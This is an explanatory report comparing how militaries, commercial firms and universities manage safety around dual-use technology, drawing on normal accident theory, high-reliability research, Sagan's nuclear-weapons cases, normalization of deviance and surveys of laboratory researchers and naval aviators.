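# Do militaries, firms and universities differ in safety culture around dual-use technology?

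## What is being compared and how safety culture is measured

Dual-use technology is technology or knowledge that has useful applications but can also cause serious harm, by accident or by misuse. Nuclear engineering is a familiar example, since the same enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Research on dangerous viruses, much of industrial chemistry and a good deal of software also qualify. Militaries, commercial firms and universities all work with such technology. Their reputations, the military's for secrecy, firms' for haste and academics' for disliking inspectors, are weak evidence of how they handle danger. Whether they differ in this has become a practical question for artificial intelligence, because private companies build the most capable systems and some critics would prefer that a government or a scientific consortium build them.

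### Dual use and the ways it goes wrong

Governments and scholars define dual use differently. *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, by Harris, Acton and Lin, presents several definitions. The European Commission has used the term for goods and software with both civil and military uses, and American export rules define it similarly. That definition suits nuclear equipment. For biology, a 2004 report from the US National Academy of Sciences contrasted legitimate use for human betterment with misuse for bioterrorism, a distinction based on the user's purpose. A group at the University of Maryland also included beneficial research that could inadvertently do harm. A comparison of safety needs a definition as broad as Maryland's, because the narrower ones would leave out accidents such as a virus escaping from a civilian vaccine laboratory through a torn glove.

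Even the broad definition groups together dangers that call for different defenses. An accident is harm that nobody intended, such as a needle slipping in a pathogen laboratory or an AI model doing damage its makers did not foresee. Theft is taking material, equipment or knowledge without any right to it, such as a vial from the laboratory or a copy of an AI model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Insider misuse is deliberate harm by a person whose job gives them access, such as a laboratory employee who releases a pathogen or an engineer at an AI company who uses an unreleased model for private ends.

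An institution can be good at preventing accidents but poor at preventing theft or misuse by its own staff, and measures against one problem sometimes make another worse. Guards and compartmentalized work make theft harder, but they can also keep one team from hearing about another team's accident. Open publication spreads the lessons of an accident quickly but may give a thief useful knowledge. Vetting may keep out some dangerous people, but it does little about someone who changes after ten years on the job. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, uses separate terms for security and safety. Its *Self-assessment of Nuclear Security Culture in Facilities and Activities* covers the attitudes and behavior that support security, meaning protection against theft and sabotage, while its guidance on safety culture deals mainly with human error.

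### Who owns the work

The three types of institution differ in who owns the work and whom their leaders answer to. A military program belongs to a state, and its leaders answer through a chain of command to a government. A commercial firm belongs to its investors, and its leaders answer to a board. A university's leaders answer to trustees or a ministry, and to the bodies that fund research. But the principal investigator, the academic who leads a university laboratory, decides most of what happens at the bench and largely sets the laboratory's habits. The National Research Council's *Safe Science* (2014), a study of academic chemistry in the United States, describes principal investigators as working autonomously, with students and junior researchers who depend on them for money and careers.

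Many of the most important organizations don't fit neatly into any one of these types. The government owns Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, but a company called Triad National Security runs it under contract. Triad's partners are the research institute Battelle, the University of California and the Texas A&M University System, and its customer is the National Nuclear Security Administration, a civilian agency inside the Department of Energy. The Texas A&M University System's *Feds Extend Management Contract for Los Alamos National Lab* reports that Triad holds the contract until October 2028 and that the laboratory has more than 15,000 employees. The DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts* explains that under contracts of this kind, the government sets the research objectives and exercises the controls needed for safety and security,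 while the contractor runs the laboratory from day to day.

Lockheed Martin, the American defense contractor that makes the F-35 fighter, has shareholders and about 123,000 employees. In its annual filing for 2025, the company reports classified work in all four business segments. It drew 65 percent of its sales from the Department of Defense in 2024, according to its own statement in Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*. Its managers answer both to investors and to one customer that can ruin the business, and the state sets the secrecy rules they work under.

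The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs and staffs Lincoln Laboratory, but the military provides most of its funding. In fiscal 2025, the laboratory had about 4,500 MIT employees and received 90 percent of its funding from the Department of Defense, according to MIT's *Lincoln Laboratory*. ExecutiveGov's *MIT Books $12.2B Air Force Contract for Lincoln Lab R&D Center Operation* reports that the $12.2 billion Air Force contract runs to March 2030 and that most of the work takes place at an Air Force base.

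Los Alamos and Lincoln are both federally funded research and development centers, a legal category with 41 members, according to Gallo (2026), *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*. Together these centers carry out 17 percent of the research and development that the US government funds, though some of them work on cancer or astronomy rather than weapons. Gallo explains that the government used contractors partly because of a belief that its rules on pay and hiring kept good scientists away. Another 15 research centers are inside universities and have military sponsors. Anyone who compares universities with the military has to decide where all these centers belong. Analysts could classify an accident at Los Alamos as military, corporate or academic, and where serious accidents are few, reclassifying one may change how the sectors rank.

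Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is easier to assign to one type of institution, because as of December 2026 firms build it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models and have stronger ones they have not released. The best models whose weights anyone can download come from Chinese companies and are some months behind.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that experience with reactors and viruses carries over to companies like these. It says that safety depends on the people, incentives and procedures around a model as well as on the model itself, and it objects to treating AI as so alien that safety must be reinvented. The four authors work at a naval graduate school, Google and two universities, so all three types of institution are represented. The paper also rejects worry about catastrophes from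 hypothetical future AI, but its point about organizations doesn't depend on that claim.

### Culture, compliance and climate

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, an expert panel that advises the head of the IAEA, introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. The panel returned to the term in 1988 but did not define it precisely until the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), which describes it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, that ensure safety issues get the attention they deserve "as an overriding priority".

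Read strictly, that wording covers only good cultures. A plant whose managers put output first would have no safety culture, which makes it hard to compare better safety cultures with worse ones. Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2018) adopt a more neutral definition from the researcher Guldenmund, who includes any aspect of an organization's culture that affects attitudes and behavior that raise or lower risk. In the same neutral sense, safety culture is the shared habits, priorities and beliefs that shape how an organization treats danger when no rule applies or when following the rules means giving something up.

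Compliance is simpler than safety culture, since it only means that people follow the rules. A compliant laboratory can still have a poor culture, because no rule covers the experiment that starts behaving strangely at the end of the day, and because following some rules means a week's delay just before a deadline. The nuclear panel proposed asking whether people follow procedures when a quicker method is available, and whether they stop and think when something unforeseen happens. It expected every organization to reply that it already did all this, which is partly why it added an appendix of questions for self-examination.

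The panel's reassessment of Chernobyl, which the IAEA published in 1992, describes the reverse failure, in which good rules exist but are not followed. The panel found that many of the requirements of a safety culture seemed to exist in Soviet regulations, but the authorities did not enforce them. It found the deficiency as much among designers and regulators as among the plant's operators. On this view, an organization's safety culture depends partly on those responsible for overseeing it.

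Safety climate is narrower than safety culture and refers to what staff say in a questionnaire about safety in their workplace at one moment. The idea predates the concept of safety culture. Griffin and Curcuruto trace it to a 1980 definition by the psychologist Dov Zohar, who meant the shared picture that workers have of safety in their organization. Some researchers study culture through slow methods, such as observation and interviews, and climate through cheap surveys, but many do not distinguish between the two terms. Ellis, Falkland and colleagues (2023), in *Issues and complexities in safety culture assessment in healthcare*, report more than 51 definitions of safety culture and at least 220 surveys of culture or climate across industries, with no agreed standard among them.

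The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) applies to safety a scheme from the organizational theorist Edgar Schein. Schein divides culture into visible artifacts, such as dress codes and the way bosses hand out rewards; declared values, such as mission statements; and shared assumptions so deep that members seldom put them into words. A survey can capture the first two, but the third is harder to capture because people cannot easily report beliefs they have never noticed they hold.

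Low response rates can also make survey results less reliable. When the US Federal Aviation Administration's safety office surveyed its own staff, 30 percent replied in 2022 and 37 percent in 2023, when the questionnaire was shorter. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets 70 percent or more in its own surveys, according to the National Academies. Ellis and colleagues cite 60 percent as a common threshold for trusting the result, because people who don't reply may differ from those who do. Ellis and colleagues also describe a French university hospital where averaging the same answers in a different way raised the worst department's teamwork score by more than 10 percent. Comparing different types of institution is probably harder still, because people judge their workplace against what they are used to. A weapons engineer and a first-year doctoral student who both agree that "management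 takes safety seriously" may be describing very different management.

### Counting incidents

Incident records seem more reliable than opinions. *Safe Science* calls counts of accidents and lost-time injuries lagging indicators because they record harm after it has happened, and recommends collecting near misses as well. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't because of luck or a last barrier, such as a flask cracking behind a closed shield.

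Raw counts mislead in two ways, and a small invented example shows both. Suppose two laboratories do similar work for one year.

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 400 | 100 |
| Incidents that really happened | 20 | 10 |
| Share that staff reported | 80% | 30% |
| Reported incidents | 16 | 3 |
| Reported incidents per 100 workers | 4 | 3 |
| True incidents per 100 workers | 5 | 10 |

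A reports more than five times as many incidents as B, but A is also four times as large. The usual correction is to compare incident rates, meaning incidents divided by a measure of activity such as licenses, workers or reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). A's rate is still higher, by a ratio of 4 to 3, even though a worker at B actually faces twice the risk of a worker at A. The remaining error is reporting bias, which arises when some organizations report a larger share of their incidents than others.

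A laboratory's reported incident rate equals its true rate multiplied by the share of incidents that staff report. If laboratories A and B have reported rates of 4 and 3, B is more dangerous whenever its staff report less than three quarters of the share that A's staff do. For example, if A's staff report 80 percent of incidents, B is more dangerous if its staff report less than 60 percent. Outsiders can usually find the number of reports and sometimes the headcount, but rarely the share of incidents reported, so they need some other reason to think that two institutions report about equally. Without one, a modest difference in reported rates is weak evidence that one institution is safer than the other.

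Reporting bias is a particular problem here because willingness to report is itself part of safety culture. The nuclear panel wanted managers to treat errors mainly as a source of experience, and warned against punishing people in ways that encourage concealment. It considered it a good sign when people reported errors that had no apparent consequences. A laboratory that follows this advice will record more incidents without having become more dangerous. Targets can lower the number of recorded incidents without making work safer. Lockheed Martin states that it sets quarterly and yearly targets for workplace injuries and illnesses. Managers at any company can meet such targets by preventing injuries or by discouraging reports, and the resulting figure looks the same.

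Deaths are harder to hide than spills, so comparisons of deaths suffer less from this bias. But deaths are rare and disasters rarer, so a record without them can be weak evidence of safety. A laboratory with a 9.5 percent chance of a disaster every year, which almost anyone would call intolerable, would still have about a one in twenty chance of going thirty years without one. Near misses are far more common, which makes them an attractive substitute, but they are also the easiest events to leave unrecorded.

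## What organization theory predicts for each kind of institution

Organization theorists have argued since the 1980s about why some dangerous operations fail and others don't. Economists have a separate explanation, based on who pays for the damage. Few of these writers set out to compare militaries, firms and universities, but their theories imply different rankings of the three.

### Normal accidents

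The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The theory holds that complex, tightly coupled systems will sometimes fail badly however well people manage them. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow calls a system interactively complex when its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot readily see. He calls it tightly coupled when its steps follow quickly in a fixed order, with little slack and few substitutes, so that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple and a university is complex but loosely coupled.

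At Three Mile Island, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but their valves were closed. Pressure in the reactor rose and opened a relief valve, which stuck open and let cooling water escape. A newly installed indicator light led the operators to think the valve had shut. Perrow counts four failures and judges the staff could easily have handled any one alone. Together, they produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training and cut back the emergency water, which made matters worse. More than half the core melted. Perrow thinks all of it might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours in had not seen what was wrong.

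Perrow applies his theory to few disasters. He classes Chernobyl and the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India as avoidable, because designers, managers and workers made large mistakes. System accidents, his term for accidents like the one at Three Mile Island, can happen without a serious mistake by anyone. They come from the technology, so on a strict reading, a navy and a company that run identical reactors face the same risk of a system accident.

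Owners still affect safety through the designs they choose and the output they demand. Perrow says that American power companies took a small, relatively safe reactor from the nuclear navy and enlarged it to an unsafe size to make electricity more cheaply. Pressure for output multiplies the small failures that can combine into a large one, and Perrow thinks that competition and privatization have increased this pressure.

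Perrow also describes a dilemma for managers. A tightly coupled system needs central control, because only the people at the top of the organization see all of it and there is no time for debate. But if the system is also complex, it needs local control, because only the people at the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small failures. He doubts that one organization can do both.

### High-reliability organizations

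A group at the University of California, Berkeley, thought it had found organizations that did both. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, later joined by the psychologist Karl Weick, studied "high-reliability organizations", which they believed ran hazardous operations with very few failures because of how they were organized. Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, lists the original cases: the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic control, the power operations of Pacific Gas and Electric, and two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. The group later added Pacific Gas and Electric's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Because the sample included a civilian agency, a commercial firm and a navy, high-reliability theory does not predict that militaries are safer than firms.

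*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) found that the steep hierarchy on aircraft carriers flattened during flight operations. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had the authority and the duty to halt flights on seeing a danger. Superiors did not punish sailors for mistaken halts and often praised them for correct ones. As many as a dozen people listened in while crews set the gear that catches each landing aircraft. By April 1987, aircraft had made 250,000 such landings on the USS *Enterprise*, involving about a million settings, and no recorded setting error had led to the loss of an aircraft.

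Air traffic control and the power company relied more on careful selection, long training and stable teams. Controllers also kept aircraft miles apart to leave time to correct mistakes. Weick and colleagues drew five habits from cases like these: constant attention to possible failure, reluctance to accept simple explanations, closeness to daily operations, readiness to recover from surprises, and deference to whoever knows most, whatever their rank.

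The carriers' safety record is less clear than it looks. The Navy did not document setting errors that someone caught in time, so the record omits these near misses. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, but those are counts for all naval aircraft, not rates. The flight deck is also only part of the ship. Rochlin and colleagues mention that the *Enterprise* had recently run aground off San Diego during a demanding exercise, and that its navigation bridge worked under more formal rules than its flight deck.

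### Sagan's test and the Thule crash

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal. The case should have favored high-reliability theory, because no weapon had ever detonated by accident, national leaders cared intensely about preventing such an accident, and the military could isolate, train and discipline its people in ways no civilian employer can. Sagan searched formerly classified archives for the conditions each theory treats as important and examined their effects. He found many close calls that outsiders had not known about.

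His best-known case concerns redundancy, the use of backups. If two warning channels each fail on one day in 100, independently of each other, both fail on one day in 10,000. But if a shared cause also disables both on one day in 1,000, which engineers call a common-mode failure, they fail together about 11 times as often.

Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers, relied on a radar station at Thule in Greenland for warning of Soviet missiles. If Thule went silent, headquarters could not tell a technical fault from an attack, so from 1961 a B-52 bomber circled over the base to watch it. In November 1961 headquarters lost contact with all three of its early-warning stations at once, because supposedly separate telephone and telegraph routes ran through a single relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. Bomber crews across the United States started their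 engines. A B-52 near Thule then reached the base by radio and reported that there had been no attack.

On January 21, 1968, the precaution itself led to an accident. A pilot on the Thule flight had put foam cushions over a heating vent, and they caught fire. Six of the seven crew members ejected safely and one died. The bomber crashed on sea ice about seven and a half miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. Their conventional explosives detonated and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

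Headquarters had three ways to learn what was happening at Thule: direct radio, radio relayed through the B-52, and an alarm that responded to the flash of a nuclear explosion. If one of the B-52's bombs had exploded near enough to the base, both radio links would have gone dead and the alarm would have signaled a nuclear blast, just as in a Soviet attack. The aircraft, which was sent to prevent false alarms, could therefore have caused a convincing one. Nobody can say how likely this was, but at the time no one could guarantee that an accident involving the bomber would not set off a nuclear explosion.

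Thule also illustrates Sagan's point about parochial interests, the tendency of parts of an organization to protect their own missions and budgets. In 1966 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara proposed cutting the airborne alert flights because the radar network was complete and missiles had taken over much of the bombers' role. Strategic Air Command and the Joint Chiefs of Staff resisted, and the two sides settled on four bombers a day. The flights continued despite another crash involving nuclear weapons that year, at Palomares, Spain. Strategic Air Command kept one bomber watching Thule without the knowledge of civilian authorities, who it believed did not need to know. According to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, the United States ended airborne alert the day after the Thule crash.

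Learning was slow elsewhere too. In August 1962 a nuclear-armed B-52 strayed toward Soviet airspace. Commanders decided to move the route but had not issued the orders by October, so bombers flew the old one throughout the Cuban missile crisis. During the same crisis, radar operators reported an attack on Florida while a test tape was simulating a missile launch. The military built a separate site for such tests only after an exercise tape in 1979 put a full-scale Soviet attack on the screens of four command centers.

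High-reliability theorists count military discipline as an advantage. Sagan thinks the loyalty and isolation that make crews follow procedures also give them reasons to protect their unit's reputation, and that secrecy stops outsiders from noticing. Discipline may therefore lower both the number of errors and the share that people report.

Sagan's later work adds two more ways backups can do harm. People may shirk because they expect someone else to act, and leaders may take larger risks because they feel protected. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a site that keeps adding guards and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. To illustrate the security case with invented numbers, if each guard has a one in 1,000 chance of being a thief, a site with 50 guards has about a 5 percent chance of employing at least one. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*,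 contends, however, that an earlier article in the journal *Risk Analysis* exaggerated the pitfalls of redundancy.

### Reliable but unsafe

La Porte replied in 1994 that the two theories were not rivals and that the Berkeley research followed on from Perrow's. Perrow disagreed, and suspected the Berkeley researchers of "going native" by spending too long with the people they studied. According to Bourrier, Perrow and Sagan relied on documents, many written after something had gone wrong, whereas the Berkeley group mostly watched and interviewed people during ordinary work. Each method probably biases its users toward what they found. Bourrier also says the group decided in advance which organizations counted as highly reliable. Its work therefore describes well how some successful organizations behave, but it is weak evidence that the behavior caused the success, since nobody checked whether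 less successful organizations behaved the same way.

In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, the engineers Leveson, Dulac and colleagues make a more basic objection. They argue that both camps confuse reliability with safety. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it avoids unacceptable losses. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed although every part worked as specified. Its legs produced a brief, expected signal as they unfolded, which the software treated as a landing, so it shut down the engines too early. Similarly, a chemical plant can meet every production target while poisoning people who live nearby.

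Leveson and colleagues also doubt that either theory classifies organizations correctly. Perrow rates nuclear weapons as more accident-prone than mining or manufacturing, but no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, while mines and refineries have poor safety records. Perrow conceded that he might have inferred a system's complexity partly from how often it failed. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control have plenty of slack. A sailor can safely stop a landing because the sky around a carrier is nearly empty, whereas a pilot who abandons a landing at a busy airport may fly into another aircraft.

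For comparing institutions, the most important part of this critique is about goals. The Berkeley group watched carriers in peacetime, when the main purpose was to launch and recover aircraft safely and bad weather was reason enough to stop. In war, speed may matter more. Firms and research laboratories resemble the wartime carrier, since they exist to produce something other than safety. They also change their technology constantly, while La Porte described the organizations he studied as knowing nearly everything technical about their work, which developers of frontier AI do not.

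Leveson and colleagues know of only one program that clearly put safety first in practice, the US Navy's SUBSAFE, which keeps submarine hulls watertight and makes sure that a flooding submarine can recover. The program had not lost a submarine through a failed hull in 45 years. But flooding ruins any mission, so safety and performance hardly conflict, and no competitor can put the Navy out of business. The example supports the narrow claim that a military can be extremely safe against a well-understood danger that also threatens its mission.

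### Drift

Organizations can also become less safe without anyone deciding that they should. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called one such process the normalization of deviance. People depart from a standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new standard. Then they depart a little further. Vaughan studied the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed. Engineers at NASA and its contractor had seen damaged seals on earlier flights and had come to treat the damage as acceptable. Leveson and colleagues add that having a backup seal made managers overconfident.

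The agency went through something similar before it lost the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Foam had been falling off the fuel tank for two decades, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, report that the shuttle had just over 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, and that it flew with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems with those components.

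Drift occurred at NASA, a civilian agency with no shareholders, so it does not require a profit motive. Vaughan attributes it partly to budget pressure, and a deadline, a grant renewal or a military alert could presumably have the same effect. During the Cuban missile crisis, an Air Force base in Montana rushed its first Minuteman missile into service without the normal safety checks and stored the launch codes beside it, so that one person could have launched it. Organizations of the same type also differ. Bourrier studied four civilian nuclear plants and found that staff improvised around the rules often at some and rarely at others, which she attributes to how the plants organized their work.

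### What firms gain from safety

In the economic theory of the firm, managers spend money on preventing accidents when the accidents would cost the firm more than preventing them. Courts can make the firm pay damages, insurers can raise its premiums, and customers can leave. These pressures should work well against harms that are frequent, visible and small enough for the firm to pay for.

Legal liability works badly against catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose that a firm worth $2 billion has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage, and that a precaution costing $100 million a year would halve the chance. The precaution would prevent an average of $250 million of damage a year, which is more than it costs. But the owners can lose at most $2 billion, so it would save them only about $10 million a year, and they have no financial reason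 to buy it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, since a court cannot collect a judgment from a defendant without the money. A larger firm has more to lose and so more reason to be careful, but the same problem arises if the possible damage exceeds what the firm is worth.

Compulsory insurance could help if insurers inspected what they insured. Perrow describes a reinsurance company that earned so much from currency trading that it cut its inspectors and encouraged the rest to sign up overly risky properties. In *Organizing America*, a later book quoted in *Why do regulatory organizations fail?* (2019), he says that corporations pass the cost of accidents on to society and that American regulation does relatively little to stop them.

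Reputation is a weaker check on rare disasters than on common faults, because customers cannot tell whether a firm has avoided disaster through safety or luck. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 chemical releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as catastrophic. None were, mostly because of wind, location or timing, so the firms responsible faced far milder consequences than their risks warranted. Firms can also shift danger to contractors. Perrow cites research on petrochemical plants that gave the riskiest maintenance work to contractors, whose deaths did not appear in the industry's safety statistics.

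Competition makes delay expensive for firms, but rushing may save less time than managers expect. Leveson and colleagues simulated NASA's program to return people to the Moon and found that speeding up development made the design much less safe and shortened the schedule by less than 2 percent, because rushed work had to be redone. Emphasizing safety early improved both schedule and budget. The simulation was of a government program, but a firm whose managers understood the result would have a commercial reason to be careful.

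Governments can pay for larger disasters than any firm can, but the officials who take the risks do not pay personally. Regulators also find it hard to punish another part of the state.

### Universities and their laboratories

Perrow's description of universities as loosely coupled fits their administration, where another dean can step in for an absent one and a department can usually reverse a bad decision. It fits their laboratories less well, because some hazards there are tightly coupled. A flask of unstable chemicals can explode faster than anyone can react, and Perrow lists genetic engineering among the newer risky systems. Laboratories are loosely coupled to one another, so a fire in one rarely disables others, but lessons from it may not reach them.

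In a university lab, the principal investigator decides how the work proceeds and receives most of the credit for a discovery, but a student is more likely to be injured and the university is more likely to be sued. Incentive theory therefore predicts that universities will take less care than firms with everyday hazards. A vice president for research who wants safer practice has to persuade hundreds of principal investigators, some with tenure and their own grants.

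Short-stay students seem to make this worse, but turnover alone does not seem to be the cause. Almost the whole crew of an aircraft carrier changes every 40 months, less time than most doctoral students spend in a laboratory. Rochlin and colleagues credit the Navy's success partly to constant training and partly to long-serving chief petty officers, who move between similar ships and teach the newcomers. When the Navy cut one carrier's preparation by two weeks, the danger to crew and equipment visibly rose. In many university laboratories, an older student trains a younger one and then graduates. A permanent technician or laboratory manager could train newcomers as the chief petty officers do, so universities that employ such people should have better safety records than those that don't.

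### Predictions to check

The theories disagree most about militaries. A clean official record is consistent with both high-reliability theory, in which accidents are rare, and Sagan's account, in which luck keeps near misses from becoming accidents and secrecy hides them. Distinguishing between the two requires evidence that the organization did not choose to release, such as declassified files or outside investigations. Sagan studied only the military, so the entries for firms and universities in his row of the table extend his argument.

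| Theory | Military program | Commercial firm | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal accident theory | Rare, severe accidents in complex, tightly coupled work such as missile warning | The same risk for the same technology, plus more ordinary failures where competition pushes output | Many small accidents that stay in one laboratory, unless the material itself can spread |
| High-reliability theory | Very few accidents where training is constant and juniors can stop work | Equally few where the public will not tolerate failure, as at a nuclear utility | More accidents, because few laboratories have constant training or cross-checks |
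| Sagan's account | A clean public record, many hidden near misses and repeated errors | Concealment where staff fear blame or divisions compete | Less secrecy, but little learning between laboratories |
| Leveson and colleagues | Excellent control of stable, well-understood dangers, and worse control in war or crisis | Worse safety when products change fast and deadlines press | Worse safety when the research is new and nobody oversees the whole hazard |
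| Normalization of deviance | Shortcuts that grow during alerts and budget cuts | Shortcuts that grow before launches and deadlines | Habits that drift separately in each laboratory |
| Incentive theory | Care that depends on what commanders and politicians reward | Good control of frequent, visible harm and too little spending against catastrophe | Weak control of everyday hazards, because investigators bear little of the cost |

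## Surveys of attitudes and habits at work

Surveys are an inexpensive way to test some of the theories' predictions. Some researchers have compared university, government and company scientists, and others have compared naval aviators with hospital staff. No large survey seems to have used the same questions for a military program, a firm and a university, so any ranking of all three has to combine results from different questionnaires.

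### University, government and company laboratories

*Laboratory safety attitudes and practices* (Schröder, Huang and colleagues, 2015) makes the most direct comparison. It uses answers that researchers in the United States gave to an international survey in 2012. The questions covered how risky they thought their work was, whether they felt safe, what training they had received, what protective equipment they wore, how they assessed an experiment's risks and whether a supervisor checked on them.

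Four fifths of the respondents worked at universities, so the results for government and industry are much less precise.

| | Universities | Government | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 991 | 133 | 120 |
| Share of all respondents | 80% | 11% | 10% |
| Largest margin of error, if the sample had been random | ±3 points | ±8 points | ±9 points |

Chance could easily produce a gap of several points between government and industry.

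Many organizations have an approved form on which researchers describe an experiment's hazards before starting it. The form leaves a record that somebody else can check, but researchers can fill it in without thinking carefully. A chemist who talks a reaction through with a colleague may be safer than one who only ticks boxes.

How often researchers use such forms depends partly on the law. According to Scientific American's *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks*, almost two thirds of British scientists in the larger survey used their organization's form, which the national safety regulator requires. Among American scientists, only a quarter used their organization's form, and more than half said they assessed risk "informally".

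Company researchers wore lab coats and eye protection more consistently than researchers in universities or government. University and government researchers were more likely to follow the rules on protective equipment if they thought their work was dangerous. *Risk Perception in Academic Laboratories* (Schröder, 2018) reports that perceived danger made no difference in industry, because companies had standardized the behavior. The company habit is probably safer, since researchers in all three groups rated their work as less risky than their employers did, and people who underestimate a hazard will still wear goggles if everyone around them does.

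Schröder and colleagues concluded that industry had the best functioning safety culture and universities the least established. APLU, an association of American public universities, quotes this conclusion in its safety guide. The ranking was based on protective equipment and risk assessment. Lab coats and goggles protect the wearer, but they do little to prevent a theft or a toxic release. The results for government laboratories also provide little evidence about militaries, because a government laboratory may belong to a public health agency rather than an army.

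Differences within universities were large too. Among students and junior researchers whose principal investigator did not actively support safety, 72 percent reported witnessing or experiencing three or more major injuries, compared with 36 percent where the principal investigator checked on safety. Both figures look too high, because only 30 percent of all respondents in the larger survey had witnessed even one major injury. They may describe a narrower group, such as juniors who had already seen one, so the two-to-one ratio is more believable than the percentages. Schröder cautioned that the relationship was "not necessarily causal". Careful supervisors may also run laboratories with fewer hazards.

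In a 2013 letter, three executives from the chemical and materials companies Dow, DuPont and Corning claimed a far wider gap between universities and industry. They cited federal statistics to argue that researchers were 11 times more likely to be hurt in academic laboratories than in industrial ones (Evans, *Just how safe is working in a laboratory*). The executives had an interest in the result, and injury statistics suffer from reporting bias. That bias could make the gap look larger or smaller than it is, because companies have reasons to keep recorded injuries low, and more than a quarter of junior researchers in the 2012 survey had hidden an injury from their supervisor.

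### Feeling safe and being hurt

The University of California's Center for Laboratory Safety commissioned the 2012 survey with BioRAFT, a safety software firm, and launched it with the publisher of *Nature*. It was part of a wave of work that followed the death of a young research assistant in a laboratory fire at the University of California, Los Angeles. About 2,400 scientists replied, mostly from the United States and Britain.

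Of the respondents, 86 percent called their laboratory a safe place to work. Yet just under half had been injured at work, with injuries ranging from animal bites to chemical inhalation, and 30 percent had witnessed at least one injury that needed medical attention. These answers can be consistent, because a laboratory can be reasonably safe and still have one bad accident in ten years. It is harder to reconcile a safe workplace with the answers on training and working alone. Only 60 percent had received training on the specific hazards they worked with, and about two thirds said that people in their laboratory worked alone at least several times a week.

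Evans reports that 94 percent of senior scientists but only 69 percent of juniors thought appropriate safety measures were in place. About 40 percent of juniors said that people worked alone in their laboratory every day, compared with 26 percent of seniors. Juniors spend more hours at the bench, so they are probably better informed. A survey that reached mainly professors in universities and mainly technicians in companies could therefore produce a misleading ranking of their safety.

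Ezenwa, Talpade and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Improved Safety Culture in Academic and Industrial Chemical Laboratories*, invited about 150 university laboratory heads and 60 companies to answer surveys, and received 31 academic and 26 company replies. Roughly 80 percent of the academic laboratories gave new researchers training specific to the laboratory and 90 percent had written procedures for hazardous work, but only about 70 percent had a review process for new or modified experiments. More than half of the academic respondents were principal investigators or other faculty, and most respondents thought safety culture was stronger in their own group than in their department or university. The companies answered a different set of ten questions, mainly about how they identify chemical hazards. The study is useful for collecting good practices, but it cannot show which sector is safer,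 and Ezenwa and colleagues warn against generalizing from it.

*From Survey to Action* (2026) analyzed answers from 245 laboratory workers at one large American university and found that 96 percent called their laboratory safe, although 52 percent described its work as moderately or highly risky. Even in the high-risk group, about 90 percent felt safe. Graduate students were less likely than faculty to say so. Only 68 percent reported that their laboratory documented near misses, and a quarter had trouble finding their required training. Asking people whether they feel safe is of little use for comparing institutions, because nearly everyone says yes whatever the danger. Questions about specific habits, such as recording near misses, are more informative.

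### Naval aviators and hospital staff

The best-known survey evidence on the military compares it with medicine. *Differences in Safety Climate between Hospital Personnel and Naval Aviators* (Gaba, Singer and colleagues, 2003) reports answers to 23 similar questions from 2,989 staff at 15 hospitals and 6,901 naval aviators in 226 squadrons. The researchers decided in advance which answers would suggest a lack of a good safety climate. These made up 17.5 percent of hospital staff's answers and 5.6 percent of aviators'. In emergency departments, operating rooms and other especially hazardous parts of the hospitals, the rate was 20.9 percent. On some questions, hospital staff were up to 12 times as likely as aviators to give such an answer.

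Singer and colleagues repeated the comparison in a study published in 2010, using 16 questions answered in about 2007. It covered 13,841 workers at 67 American hospitals, 5,511 at 30 veterans' hospitals and 14,854 naval aviators. The aviators' results were again about three times better on average, and better on every question. Naval commanders and their frontline personnel also agreed more about the safety climate than hospital managers and their staff did. But hospitals varied a great deal. One matched naval aviation on average, and at least one beat the Navy's result on all but three questions, so a civilian institution can evidently reach the same standard.

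Neither study included a university laboratory or a weapons program. Aviators and nurses also do very different jobs, and the aviators' better scores could come from military organization, from aviation or from an unwillingness to criticize superiors.

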